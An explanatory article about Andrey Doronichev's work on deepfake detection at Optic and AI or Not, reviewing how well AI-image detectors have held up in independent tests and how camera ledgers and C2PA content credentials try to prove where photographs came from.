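# Andrey Doronichev on detecting deepfakes and proving where media came from

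## Who Doronichev is and why he took up the problem

Andrey Doronichev is a Russian-American product manager and entrepreneur who led YouTube's mobile business and became a director of product at Google. In March 2022 he founded Optic, a San Francisco company whose software checked whether digital images were authentic. In 2023 Optic launched AI or Not, a free website that estimates whether a person or an AI model made a picture. Around that time he gave a few interviews about the spread of AI-generated pictures and what people would need to keep telling them from real ones. He has since moved to drug discovery, and someone else runs AI or Not.

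Such pictures are a kind of synthetic media, meaning images, video or audio that a generative AI model has made or substantially altered. The model is called a generator, and Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E are well-known image generators. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show a person or event as real when it is not. *The Reason AI Has Trouble Spotting AI-Generated Images* (Alcantara, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the example of a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, which fooled a great many people in spring 2023.

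### Two questions about a file

Someone who doubts a picture can ask whether the file looks generated and where it came from. The two questions need different evidence.

A detector is a classifier, a program trained on many examples to estimate from a file's content alone whether a generator made it. Optic's team explained theirs to the photography writer Đuđić in *Bye-bye fake news*. They treat an image as a clean picture plus noise, the faint variation in brightness and colour that the eye does not register. Cameras usually leave one type of noise and generators another. The software uses spectral analysis, which expresses the noise as a mixture of frequencies, to make the two types easier to separate. It combines this with a classifier that Optic trained on millions of images from Midjourney, DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and other models. The result is an estimate that can be wrong in either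 direction. A false positive is a real item wrongly classed as synthetic.

A file's provenance is a record of where it came from and how people changed it afterwards. Many files carry some of this as metadata, the notes on date, device and software that a camera or program stores with the picture. But anyone can forge metadata, which is why Optic's team told Đuđić that their tool looked beyond it. C2PA, an open standard, is meant to make the record harder to forge by attaching signed provenance, called Content Credentials, to media files. The company behind an AI generator can also have it hide a signal, called a watermark, in its output for software to recognise later. Users see little of this, but they may see a platform label, a notice from a site or app that an item is AI-generated or altered.

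A real photograph of a flood ten years ago, posted as a picture of this week's storm, should pass any detector but would still deceive people. Exposing the deception requires knowing the photograph's history. Đuđić found a less clear-cut case when she tested AI or Not on an old family photograph that her father had taken and she had improved with MyHeritage's AI enhancer. The tool still classified it as human-made. A yes-or-no verdict can't adequately describe that picture, but a provenance record could list the enhancement.

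Doronichev tends to treat the two questions as one. In Decential's *Google’s Product Director Turned Web3 Founder Andrey Doronichev Warns*, his fullest interview on the subject, he worries about how to tell whether a human or a machine created something, then describes Optic's job as finding out where media came from. Software that could always trace the origin of media could also tell whether a machine made it. AI or Not was a detector, and even a perfect detector would not necessarily show where media came from.

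### From YouTube to counterfeit NFTs

Doronichev grew up in the Soviet Union with restricted access to information, according to the notes to The Biotech Startups Podcast's *How to Build a Startup When Everything is Against You* (2025). He emigrated, sold a company and joined Google in 2007. In *High-Throughput Discovery With Bioptic's Andrey Dobry*, an interview he gave to the Business of Biotech podcast after leaving deepfake detection, he recalls starting the YouTube app with a couple of engineers, first for Nokia phones, then for Android and Apple's App Store, and seeing it reach a billion users. According to his profile on Intro, a site where he advises founders and product managers, he was also the founding product manager of Google's virtual-reality group and helped launch Stadia, Google's game-streaming service. He also had Russian-speaking readers, and Navalny (2019), the Russian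 opposition politician, recommended his Instagram account for its posts on how business works in Silicon Valley.

Doronichev's reasons for turning to authentication differ between two interviews. In Decential's account, he went into technology to liberate information, took the Arab Spring as proof that this could work, watched people turn the same platforms into weapons, and left to authenticate information instead. He told Business of Biotech that after 13 years at Google he felt the industry had solved the large problems of access to information and was inventing new ones. He took a break, decided that machine learning was the next wave, and gathered a small research team with, in his words, a "not very clear mandate". The team was good at screening huge collections quickly, much as YouTube checks each upload, and went looking for industries that could use this.

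The plainer account is probably closer to the truth. He gave it when he was no longer selling deepfake detection, and it fits the dates, since he left Google in 2021, before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He says the war still led him to start the company and raise money much earlier than he otherwise would have, partly so that he could offer jobs to AI engineers fleeing Ukraine and Putin's Russia.

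Optic's first customers were in the NFT trade. A non-fungible token is a unique entry on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, and it grants its holder ownership of an image, a video or some other digital item. But anyone can copy an image, flip it or shift its colours, and issue a new token for the copy. The Block's *NFT fraud fighters Optic raise $11 million in seed funding round* (2022) noted that a search for "Bored Ape", a popular collection, on the marketplace OpenSea turned up numerous knock-offs. In CoinDesk's *AI-Based Startup Optic Raises $11M to Put the ‘NF’ in NFTs* (2022), Doronichev pitched the company by saying, "Without Optic, there is no real 'NF' in NFT." He had founded it with two AI researchers, Roman Doronin and Vlad Vinogradov, to compare new tokens with authentic collections and alert marketplaces to the matches.

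So the company began with origin, in a market where a wrong answer cost somebody money. A counterfeit NFT needs no generator at all.

### The danger as he described it

Doronichev's account of the danger also starts before generative AI. He told Decential that he had seen propaganda and "completely false narratives" move Russian society to the point where people attacked innocent people in their homes. He knows Russia well, and his account concerns lies in general, which state media and social platforms could spread with ordinary footage and talk.

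In March 2022, weeks into the invasion, a video circulated that seemed to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his side to lay down its arms. The New York Times reported in May 2023 that the video had alarmed Doronichev, although others quickly exposed it as a deepfake. A fake of a wartime president draws immediate scrutiny, and the president can deny it on camera the same day, but a fake that a few hundred people see in a private group gets neither scrutiny nor a public denial.

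His argument depends on those smaller fakes. He told Decential in 2023 that the technology had become cheaper and more accessible over the past year, so that anyone could now make a photorealistic image of anything and send it everywhere at once. He calls the results cheap fakes, meaning fakes that cost so little that people can make them in bulk. (Researchers often use the phrase for crude edits made without AI, such as a slowed-down clip.) Alcantara's article ends with a similar point, that the growing number of people using generated images to trick others may be a bigger problem than the images becoming harder to detect.

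Doronichev then turned from falling cost to automation. Election meddling by states used to need thousands of people at troll farms, offices that pay staff to post under false identities. With AutoGPT, an experimental 2023 program that let a language model set and carry out its own tasks, he thought that "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" could write closely targeted advertisements and run campaigns aimed at unprotected groups. He compared this to giving everyone the methods of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for political targeting with Facebook data. He spoke as if this were already possible but named no campaign that worked that way, so his claim is best read as a prediction. Agents have become far more capable since, which makes it more plausible that they could run such campaigns. He offered no evidence about audiences to show that the campaigns would change what people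 think or how they vote.

The last step is also a prediction, and he hedged it by saying only that it "might happen" that "soon enough, we won't believe anything we see online." This harm is different from believing a single fake, because someone who distrusts all pictures also dismisses a genuine photograph of a massacre, and anyone caught on camera can claim the footage is fake.

Doronichev did not draw this distinction himself, but it matters for choosing a remedy. A good detector helps people who would otherwise believe a fake, if it reaches them in time. Anatoly Kvitnitsky, who later took over AI or Not, doubted that a correction undoes the harm. He said in Decential's *AI or Not* that a viewer who learns a clip is fake still associates it with the person shown. For people who have stopped believing anything, exposing more fakes may make matters worse. They need a positive reason to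 trust a real picture, which is an argument for provenance. Doronichev also wanted provenance, in the form of a permanent ledger of camera photographs.

### AI or Not, and why he left it

AI or Not was online by mid-April 2023. Visitors could upload as many images as they liked or paste in a link, and Optic offered other companies an API that connected their software to its own so they could check images in bulk. Doronichev told Alcantara that the tool examined traces invisible to the human eye, such as variations in brightness and colour. She also reported that the tool's accuracy had dropped from 95% to 88.9% when Midjourney released a new version, and that Optic then updated the tool.

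In September 2023 Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* (2023) still described the tool as Optic's. A month later Kvitnitsky became chief executive of AI or Not. He is a Ukrainian-American who had worked in data, risk and compliance and then as an investor at Amex Ventures. He had met Doronichev in San Francisco, where they talked about the war and the risks of AI. He thought there were bigger problems to solve than counterfeit NFTs, and he planned to work on political misinformation before the 2024 elections and on checks against money laundering. He told Decential that use of the tool had risen a hundredfold since the start of the Israel-Hamas war. By August 2025, when Kertai interviewed him for *5 Q’s with Anatoly Kvitnitsky, CEO of AI or Not* (2025), the company was checking speech and video as well as images.

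Doronichev explained why he left in the Business of Biotech interview. At a TED conference in Vancouver he met Artem Cherkasov, a professor of drug discovery, who told him that chemists now had libraries of about 40 billion compounds they could make but no good way to search them. Doronichev did not take the idea seriously at first. Later, apparently in mid-2023, he presented three uses of Optic's technology to David Thacker, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which had invested in the company. One was detecting fraudulent digital art, which had revenue and customers. Another was helping banks catch AI-generated driving licences uploaded by new customers, and this trial, he says, was "showing a lot of promise". The third was drug discovery, which he included as the crazy idea. Thacker told him to choose that one because it made Doronichev's eyes light up, and founders tend to run out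 of stamina before their companies run out of money. Doronichev agreed after some time and a frank talk with his co-founders. He was over 40, he says, and had come to care more about health than about games and videos.

Commercial pressure may also have played a part. The Biotech Startups Podcast's *Why Drug Discovery Takes 15 Years* (2025) has a chapter titled "OPTIC's Market Collapse and AIorNot Spinout". The market was most likely NFTs, whose boom was over by 2023. That is hard to reconcile with his memory that the art business was "looking pretty good", and founders tend to remember a pivot as a calling. But a slump in NFTs doesn't show whether software can recognise generated images, and he called the bank trial, which came closest to that task, promising. His exit is therefore not evidence that he thought detection had failed. It is also only weak evidence that detection works, since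 a promising trial doesn't show that a tool will work on whatever people upload.

### His interests and the public record

When Doronichev gave his 2023 interviews, his company Optic was selling a way to address the danger he described. He told Decential that blockchains needed "an extra layer of infrastructure" to establish whether an image was real, generated or stolen, which is what Optic offered. OpenSea, the customer he cited, was also one of his investors. According to his Intro profile, he has also backed a tool for making fakes, the app Reface, which puts users' faces onto other people's bodies in pictures and videos. These interests don't make him wrong about cheap fakes, and his stake in Reface may even have shown him early how easy they were becoming to make.

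It is a reason to check his numbers, though. He told Decential, "Our technology detects millions of fake digital items per second," but also said it had found just over 100 million counterfeit NFTs in total. At a million a second, finding 100 million would take less than two minutes. A year earlier, the company told The Block that it processed millions of new NFTs a day, which is far more plausible. He may have meant the speed of comparisons.

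The public record of his views on detection is small, and the known material is all in English, although he has a Russian-speaking following. It consists of the CoinDesk interview from the NFT period, brief appearances in The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times in the spring of 2023, and the long Decential interview. AI or Not's *Press about us* lists one more, on AI and the authenticity of content. After that come biotech podcasts, in which detection comes up as something he used to do. The notes to The Innovators & Investors Podcast's *Driving Efficiency in Biotech Research with Andrey Doronichev of BIOPTIC* (April 2026) cover pharmaceuticals, YouTube and Stadia, but not detection. His recorded opinions on the subject are therefore those he held as a founder in 2022 and 2023, when his detector was new and he had seen it face new generators only a few times.

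## Whether detectors can keep up with generators

Detectors learn to recognise the kinds of traces in their training data, and new generators leave different ones. Optic ran into this problem soon after it launched AI or Not, and the tool's owners have responded ever since by retraining it. Retraining has worked fairly well against new generators, but much less well against files that people shrink, compress or partly edit before posting.

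### How a detector reaches a verdict

Engineers training a detector label each example as real or generated but don't have to specify which features matter. Optic's team told Đuđić that every generator leaves its own invisible imprint on an image. By 2025 AI or Not was combining the results of several models. Its chief executive, Kvitnitsky, told Kertai that the company compares pixel patterns with those in photographs from devices such as iPhones and Canon cameras.

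The user sees a confidence score, a percentage meant to show how likely the image is to be synthetic, and often a guess at which generator made it. Someone has to choose the score at which the tool flags an image, and a lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real images. The chance that an image is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the images people check, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a 90% chance that the image is fake.

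The traces a detector looks for come from the way a generator builds an image, so a new generator can change them. Older generators were often generative adversarial networks, which are good at faces. Midjourney and DALL-E use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* warns that a tool tuned to adversarial networks may do poorly on diffusion images. It also describes a detector for AI images that rated a screenshot from a face-swapped video of Vladimir Putin as probably real.

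A detector can fail when the subject of the pictures changes, even if the generator stays the same. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) trained a research detector called DE-FAKE on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL had made from captions of everyday scenes. It was right 92% of the time on similar pictures, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures the same generator made from prompts describing artworks.

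### The Midjourney release of spring 2023

Alcantara reported that a new version of Midjourney cut AI or Not's accuracy from 95% to 88.9%. The tool's error rate therefore more than doubled, from 5% to 11.1%. The tool also made mistakes on images from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on a newer DALL-E. The Daily Upside's *It's Getting Harder for Computers to Identify AI Images* added that the Midjourney picture of the Pope in a puffer coat had fooled the tool at one point.

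It is unclear how long Optic took to repair the detector. Alcantara wrote in April that the team had already updated it to spot the new Midjourney images. Đuđić wrote later, in an article that mentions the fake Pentagon explosion of late May, that Optic still needed to fine-tune its analysis for Midjourney 5. On 29 June she added that the tool now recognised those images as accurately as any others. Either the April update was only a partial fix or Optic had left an old warning on its site.

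The two accuracy figures are presumably Optic's own. Alcantara did not describe the test images, separate errors on real pictures from errors on fakes, or give a figure for the updated tool. The episode therefore shows that a single release could noticeably reduce the detector's accuracy and that Optic could respond, but not how fully the accuracy recovered.

In Alcantara's article, the phrase "arms race" comes from Kevin Guo, chief executive of the rival detection company Hive, who said that Hive had to update its model whenever the generators changed. Doronichev explained there only what his tool looked at, and he doesn't predict in any known interview whether detectors or generators will win. He did make a sweeping claim for his product, telling Decential that "Optic answers all these questions about every media item on the Internet", including whether a human or a machine made it. Optic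 could not support that claim, because its accuracy had just dropped six points.

### What a lower accuracy does to a flag

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 images, 200 of them synthetic, and is 95% accurate on both real and synthetic images. It flags 190 of the 200 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 real images (5%). Only 28% of its 680 flags are correct.

At 88.9%, it flags about 178 fakes and 1,088 real images, so the share of correct flags falls to 14%. Even before the Midjourney release, a flagged picture in this collection would more likely have been real than fake, because real pictures outnumber fakes by 49 to one. If half of the images were synthetic, as they might be in a fact-checker's pile of suspicious pictures, 95% of the detector's flags would have been right before the release.

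The assumption that the tool is equally accurate on real and fake images probably does not fit what happened in 2023, because a new version of Midjourney changes the fakes but not the real photographs. If Optic's test set was half real and half synthetic, and false positives stayed at 5%, an overall accuracy of 88.9% would mean the tool caught about 83% of fakes. In the collection of 10,000, it would flag 166 fakes and the same 490 real images. The share of correct flags would fall only from 28% to 25%, but the number of missed fakes would rise from 10 to 34. Retraining on the new images directly addresses those misses but does not by itself reduce the 490 false positives.

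Alcantara advised readers to try both Optic's tool and Hive's, and to treat an image as probably AI-generated if either flagged it. This rule is sensible for a picture someone already has good reason to doubt. If two tools with 95% accuracy and independent errors were used on the whole collection, the rule would flag nearly every fake along with about 955 real images, and only 17% of the flagged images would be fakes.

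### Early tests by outsiders

Gizmodo tested Optic's tool on the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which others had already debunked. The tool classified the image as human-made, although Optic was then claiming to identify AI images correctly 96% of the time. A single miss is weak evidence about the error rate, but people most need a detector for pictures like this one.

The New York Times tested five services, including AI or Not, on more than 100 images for *How Easy Is It to Fool A.I.-Detection Tools?* (2023). The fakes came from artists and researchers, and the real photographs came from the newspaper's archive. All five services failed on a mock-vintage picture of a giant Neanderthal among ordinary people. Hive's tool got it right when the company ran a higher-resolution copy, and Guo explained that resizing an image alters the pixels that detectors rely on. Adding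 a little almost invisible grain to a fake portrait made several detectors pass it as real.

Bellingcat, which investigates using publicly available material, tested AI or Not more closely in September 2023. The tool caught all 100 Midjourney images in their original format. It also did well on most real images, including paintings, film stills and a contributor's own photographs, but it wrongly flagged six of 20 photographs from a Canadian photography contest. These tended to be very sharp and brightly coloured. The testers then reduced the file sizes of ten Midjourney images from 1.2–2.2 megabytes to 300–500 kilobytes, and the tool classified seven of them, all photorealistic, as real. Prominent watermarks caused no errors.

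Ha and colleagues ran the largest of these early tests. They gathered 280 works by human artists in seven styles and had five generators make 350 matching images. Ordinary people generally could not tell the two apart. Optic's detector, which the researchers still called Optic, missed only 1.15% of the generated images but flagged 24.47% of the human works. Hive's missed 3.17% and flagged none of the human works. Optic's overall accuracy was 90.67%, but at those error rates it would flag about 2,400 real images in the collection of 10,000, and only 8% of its flags would be right.

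Their other results partly conflict with Bellingcat's. After heavy JPEG compression, Optic's tool, AI or Not, still caught 98% of the generated images. One likely reason is that most of their images were drawings and paintings, which the tool had also handled well in Bellingcat's compressed set. The company may also have retrained the tool between the two tests. But faint random noise, which anyone can add in seconds, cut the share of fakes it caught from 99% to 53%.

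A detector's results in one test can be a poor guide to its results in another, as Illuminarty showed. In The New York Times' test, it recognized most real photographs as real but caught only about half of the fakes. In a test by Ha and colleagues, it missed under 5% of fakes but flagged 67% of human art as fake.

### Whether faster retraining is enough

Much of the case for detectors depends on how fast their makers can now respond. Kvitnitsky told Kertai in 2025 that AI or Not updated its models several times a week. Bots searched the internet for content on which the models' accuracy might be dropping, and staff tracked new generators, including little-known ones from China. In 2023, a comparable fix had taken weeks or months.

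A study by Ha and colleagues offers independent evidence that this can work. It included Midjourney 6, the successor to the version that had caused the trouble, and Optic's detector caught every Midjourney 6 image on which it gave a definite verdict. The detectors overall had the most difficulty with Adobe's Firefly, the newest major generator in the study, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of training images. That kind of shortage eases as images from a new generator accumulate.

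Touradj Ebrahimi, who studies media security at the Swiss university EPFL, has long been pessimistic. His group develops algorithms that make deepfakes and algorithms that detect them, and sets them against each other so that both improve. In EPFL's *Deepfake Arms Race*, published around 2021, he compared this to a game of cat and mouse in which the detectors are the mice, and called it "not winnable beyond the short term". His colleague Sabine Süsstrunk agreed, saying that her latest fakes contained no artifacts to find. Ebrahimi had also begun working on signed provenance. He did not say how long the short term would last. Five years later, detectors still catch many generated images, which is longer than his remark might suggest, but their past successful updates do not show that the next one will succeed.

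Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, told The New York Times that whenever someone builds a better detector, other people can use it to build a better generator. That is a reason to expect the generators to win. Even without training a model, anyone can make twenty versions of a picture, run them all through a free public detector, and post one that passes. Weekly updates don't prevent this, because the forger tests against the current version. A later update may expose the picture, but by then most of its audience has probably seen it.

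Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, sees a similar advantage for forgers who work on files. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he said that such a forger can spend all day perfecting one fake before releasing it. An impersonator on a video call has to produce the fake live, and five seconds of video give a detector hundreds of frames to examine. He therefore expects reliable detection for live calls before files. Farid has a commercial interest because his company, GetReal, sells a product that checks calls, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

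He also describes an alternative to retraining after every release. His team looks for a trace that many generators share and that should survive recompression and resizing, then builds a technique to measure it. He can then tell a court which artifact he found instead of reporting a score. Farid considers keeping false positives very low the hardest part, because people soon ignore a tool that keeps flagging real callers, as they ignore car alarms.

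### Tests in 2026

In early 2026, Thompson reported the results of more than 1,000 scans that The New York Times ran with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* Many tools quickly spotted a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT itself did not. They had more trouble with a picture of a fictional seaside port, perhaps because some were trained mainly on faces. Overall, the tools judged real images more accurately than fake ones. Most missed the AI alterations in a photograph the White House had posted of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

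AI or Not's public model failed on some of the images. The company then ran them through its newest model and said it correctly classified them as AI. That is some evidence of quick improvement, but by then the company knew which images it had missed.

In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report testing five detectors in late April and early May for NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each of 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. One version had better lighting and a blurred background, while the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. AI or Not flagged all 15 of these deceptive versions, the best result of the five, and wrongly flagged one authentic photograph. Across all five tools,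 13% of the verdicts on authentic photographs were wrong.

This is AI or Not's best result in an independent test, though the sample is small. One error in 15 is consistent with a true false-positive rate anywhere from below 1% to about 30%. The company's website advertised 98.9% accuracy, based on its own test using an academic data set. Optic had promised the same figure for its bulk-checking service in 2023.

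The tool also flagged 87% of the lightly retouched photographs, whereas Hive's and Sightengine's flagged 27%. In 2023 the same tool had classified Đuđić's AI-enhanced family picture as human-made. Whether a real scene with AI-improved lighting counts as AI-generated depends on the definition, and Blachez and colleagues found that the detectors come with no stated definition. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images.

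Such verdicts can do harm when a picture is real. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, posted a video of himself in a café after rumours that an Iranian strike had killed or maimed him. Hive's tool gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because someone had slightly blurred the background, and users on X presented the score as proof that he was dead. Other images from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic.

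Research detectors' results vary widely from test to test. *HEDGE* (2026) describes a system that combines several models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real images and on fakes, was 96.8% across collections of images from real-world use. It reached about 99% on WildRF, a collection of pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter that it was not trained on. When files had gone through several rounds of compression, re-encoding and editing, most rival detectors still passed more than 90% of the real images but caught almost none of the fakes, because the damage had erased the faint signals they relied on.

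Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, give reason to doubt that the high score *HEDGE* reports on WildRF carries over to other images. If it did, it would be a strong argument that detectors can keep up. They used news reports, fact-checks and social media posts to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated in public, many of them as evidence for false claims, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Reviewers checked the evidence for each label, and the team kept the screenshots and compression as they found them. The AI images did not have to come from a known generator.

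Ten detectors that work from the image alone averaged 58% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They caught only 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real photographs. One of them, OmniAID, had scored 98.6% on WildRF but scored 62.5% on this benchmark. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the detectors had also become much worse at scoring fakes above real photographs. The benchmark did not test *HEDGE*, AI or Not or Hive's detector, and it covers only documented fakes. Still, its images are closer than those in older collections to what a worried reader would upload.

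Small edits were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited images, and for 17 of them, most of the models they tested accepted both versions as real. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the models correctly told the two versions apart.

General-purpose AI models that can read both images and text did better, averaging 73% balanced accuracy. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest at 79%, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging only 1.6% of the real photographs. In the collection of 10,000, 44% of its flags would be correct, compared with 28% for the detector with 95% accuracy, but it would miss 80 fakes instead of 10.

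These models can also use facts about the world, which the detectors of 2023 did not use. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. But the models often relied on clues around the picture. In 12 posts with fake images, cropping to the image removed both the text of the claim and a sign of AI generation, such as a generator's visible watermark. The share of these fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by an average of 45 percentage points after cropping.

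## Recording the origin of every real photograph

A record of where a picture came from can stay useful however realistic generators become, because it does not rely on traces in the image. In 2023, Doronichev told Decential that he wanted a tool that would show the history of any picture online and, in the longer term, a shared ledger in which every camera would register each photograph. Optic already had part of the technology for the tool. Nobody has built the ledger, but several phone and camera makers have since found ways to sign photographs without one.

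### A history for any picture

Doronichev compared the history tool to a magnifying glass for JPEGs. In his example, it would show that a picture first appeared as a photograph in The New York Times, that someone altered it in Photoshop, and that someone later changed the background with DALL-E.

Optic could have reconstructed part of such a history with the matching technology it used on NFTs. Doronichev told Business of Biotech that this was essentially a very fast similarity search engine, and that "it's all vectors". A neural network turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, so that copies of the same picture get similar lists. Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but in a simplified example with two, an original might be at (3, 4), a recoloured copy at (3.1, 3.9), and an unrelated picture at (4, −3). The copy is 0.14 away from the original, and the unrelated picture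 is about 7 away. The engine stores billions of vectors in advance and looks up those closest to a new picture's vector. According to Sber500, a start-up accelerator that Optic's co-founder Doronin had attended, the search also covered flipped, recoloured and distorted images.

Two tourists' photographs of the same tower may also have similar vectors, although neither is a copy. Lu, Nie and colleagues describe the usual solution in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*. Software first uses overall features to find candidates in a reference database, then compares the picture with each one in detail.

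Suppose the search finds copies of a flood photograph from 2016, 2019 and this week. The earlier dates show that it is not a picture of this week's flood. Comparing the copies would also show which parts someone had changed, but identifying the tool, such as Photoshop or DALL-E, would require a copy that still had its metadata or a detector that recognised the generator's traces. The photograph may also be older than 2016, because an earlier copy could exist on a site that the company had never indexed.

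Searching for earlier copies can't help with a picture that nobody has published before. The search finds nothing whether the picture is a photograph a witness took ten minutes ago or a fake someone has just generated. During breaking news, these are often the pictures people most need to check. Verifying them requires a record that starts in the camera.

### How a camera ledger would work

Doronichev asked Decential's readers to imagine a blockchain containing every real image taken by a camera "in one trustless ledger", which people could rely on without trusting whoever ran it. Each time someone took a photograph, their iPhone would record a cryptographic signature in the ledger, and eventually every camera in the world would do the same.

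He didn't describe the design further, but it could use standard cryptography. The camera computes a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The camera also holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and its maker certifies the matching public key as belonging to a genuine camera. The camera signs the hash and the time with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing it requires the private key. The camera then sends the hash and signature to the ledger, which adds the time of arrival.

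Anyone who doubts a copy of the photograph can compute its hash and look for it in the ledger. If the hash is there and the signature is valid, the copy is identical to the file the camera signed, and that file existed when the entry was made. The photograph could still be older than it seems, because the camera's clock may have been wrong or its owner may have waited before going online.

Doronichev said that "cryptographic proof of work" would help to establish authenticity, but the signature would do that. Some blockchains use proof of work to decide who adds the next batch of entries. Computers compete to solve a puzzle that takes a huge amount of calculation, which anyone rewriting old entries would have to redo. This protects the order and permanence of the entries, even if an entry is for a forged photograph. A ledger can also work without proof of work, as Ethereum, the main blockchain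 for NFTs, has since September 2022. Doronichev may have meant cryptographic proof in general.

In the same interview, he said that a blockchain guarantees that its record is unique and unchangeable but "has nothing to do with the contents of the document itself". This limitation also applies to a ledger of photographs. Somebody has to ensure that each key belongs to a real camera and that the camera signs only what its sensor captures. Only the camera's maker can do this, so people would still have to trust Apple, Sony or Nikon, however the ledger was run.

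### Weaknesses of the ledger

Most people never see the exact file that came out of the camera. Messaging apps compress pictures and editors crop them, and either change produces a hash that is not in the ledger. Optic's kind of matching could trace an altered copy to the signed original, so Doronichev's two ideas would work better together. But a near match is weaker evidence than an identical hash, because a copy with one face swapped is also very close to the original. Viewers would need to compare the two pictures, so someone would have to store the originals as well as their hashes.

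A camera can also photograph a generated picture on a screen, and the signature will be valid because the sensor captured real light. The same is true of a photo of a staged scene.

Someone who stole a camera's private key could sign any file with it. A forger might not need the key if they could get the camera to sign a file that did not come from its sensor. Because the ledger is permanent, nobody could delete the forged entries. The camera's maker could tell people to stop trusting the key, but this would also discredit the genuine photographs from that camera.

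Doronichev wanted the ledger to contain every real image, presumably so that a missing entry would suggest a picture was fake. That works only if nearly every camera records its photographs there. If 200 of 10,000 images are fakes, none of them with a valid entry, and half of the 9,800 real photographs are in the ledger, then the other 4,900 are not, and only 4% of the images without an entry are fakes. That share rises to 17% if 90% of the real photographs are in the ledger, and to 67% if 99% are.

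The ledger would also threaten photographers' privacy, even if it contained only hashes and signatures. If each camera had its own public key, anyone who connected one photograph of a protest to its photographer could find out when every other photograph from that camera was taken. A photographer in danger could not erase those entries.

The volume of data is an easier problem. Recording a trillion photographs a year individually would require about 32,000 blockchain entries a second, while Bitcoin handles around seven. But a service can combine the hashes of millions of photographs into a single hash and record only that hash on the blockchain. Each photographer then keeps a short proof that their photograph was in the batch.

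### C2PA puts the record in the file

C2PA avoids most of these difficulties by attaching the record to the picture. It was already under way when Doronichev described his ledger, though he did not mention the standard to Decential. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, Sony joined C2PA's steering committee in March 2022, the month Doronichev founded Optic.

The record is called a manifest. Furze explains in *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* that it contains assertions about what happened to the file, such as which camera took the photograph or that someone cropped it. The camera or editing program adds a hash of the picture and signs the whole package. If someone later edits the picture, a program that supports C2PA creates and signs a new manifest that includes the earlier version as an "ingredient". Software can check the result without a global ledger by verifying each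 signature, comparing the hash with the picture and checking that the signer's certificate is trustworthy.

This comes close to the magnifying glass, as long as every program in the chain takes part. Furze made a picture with ChatGPT and edited it with a Google model in Adobe Firefly. A public checking tool identified the stages, including the Google model. It found nothing on a picture from Midjourney, which had not adopted the standard.

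The manifest is metadata, so an app can remove it, and a screenshot doesn't include it. The picture then looks like any other unsigned picture. Erokhin and Komendantova (2026), in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes*, explain that C2PA therefore allows two kinds of link between a manifest and a picture. A hard binding is a hash, which no longer matches after any change to the data it covers. A soft binding is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance, and it can survive some changes. Software can use a soft binding to find a copy of the lost manifest, but only if someone has kept one in a database, so recovery requires some of the shared infrastructure that C2PA otherwise avoids.

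Even an intact manifest does not prove that a picture is truthful. When Google's messaging app began displaying Content Credentials, Sood (2026) pointed out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that they show only the history attached to a file.

### Phones and cameras in 2025 and 2026

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that he could get the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. They rejected it when Horshack forced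 them to check for revocation. Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Google built C2PA into the camera app on its Pixel phones, and the app received the highest security rating that the standard's conformance programme currently offers. But in August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated picture with a valid credential from that app. The forgery did not require extracting a signing key. Keeping keys secret is therefore not enough, because a valid signature's reliability also depends on how well the device controls what it signs.

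To address this weakness, Apple launched Reference Image, an optional camera mode, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. Apple (2026) argues that earlier systems sign a picture too late, after software has processed it, so an attacker can substitute other pixels first. In the new mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels before they leave it. The phone also establishes the earliest and latest times the photograph could have been taken. It fetches a token from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average and signs the latest one with the photograph, which therefore cannot be older than the token. After the capture, it fetches another token, which shows that the photograph existed by then.

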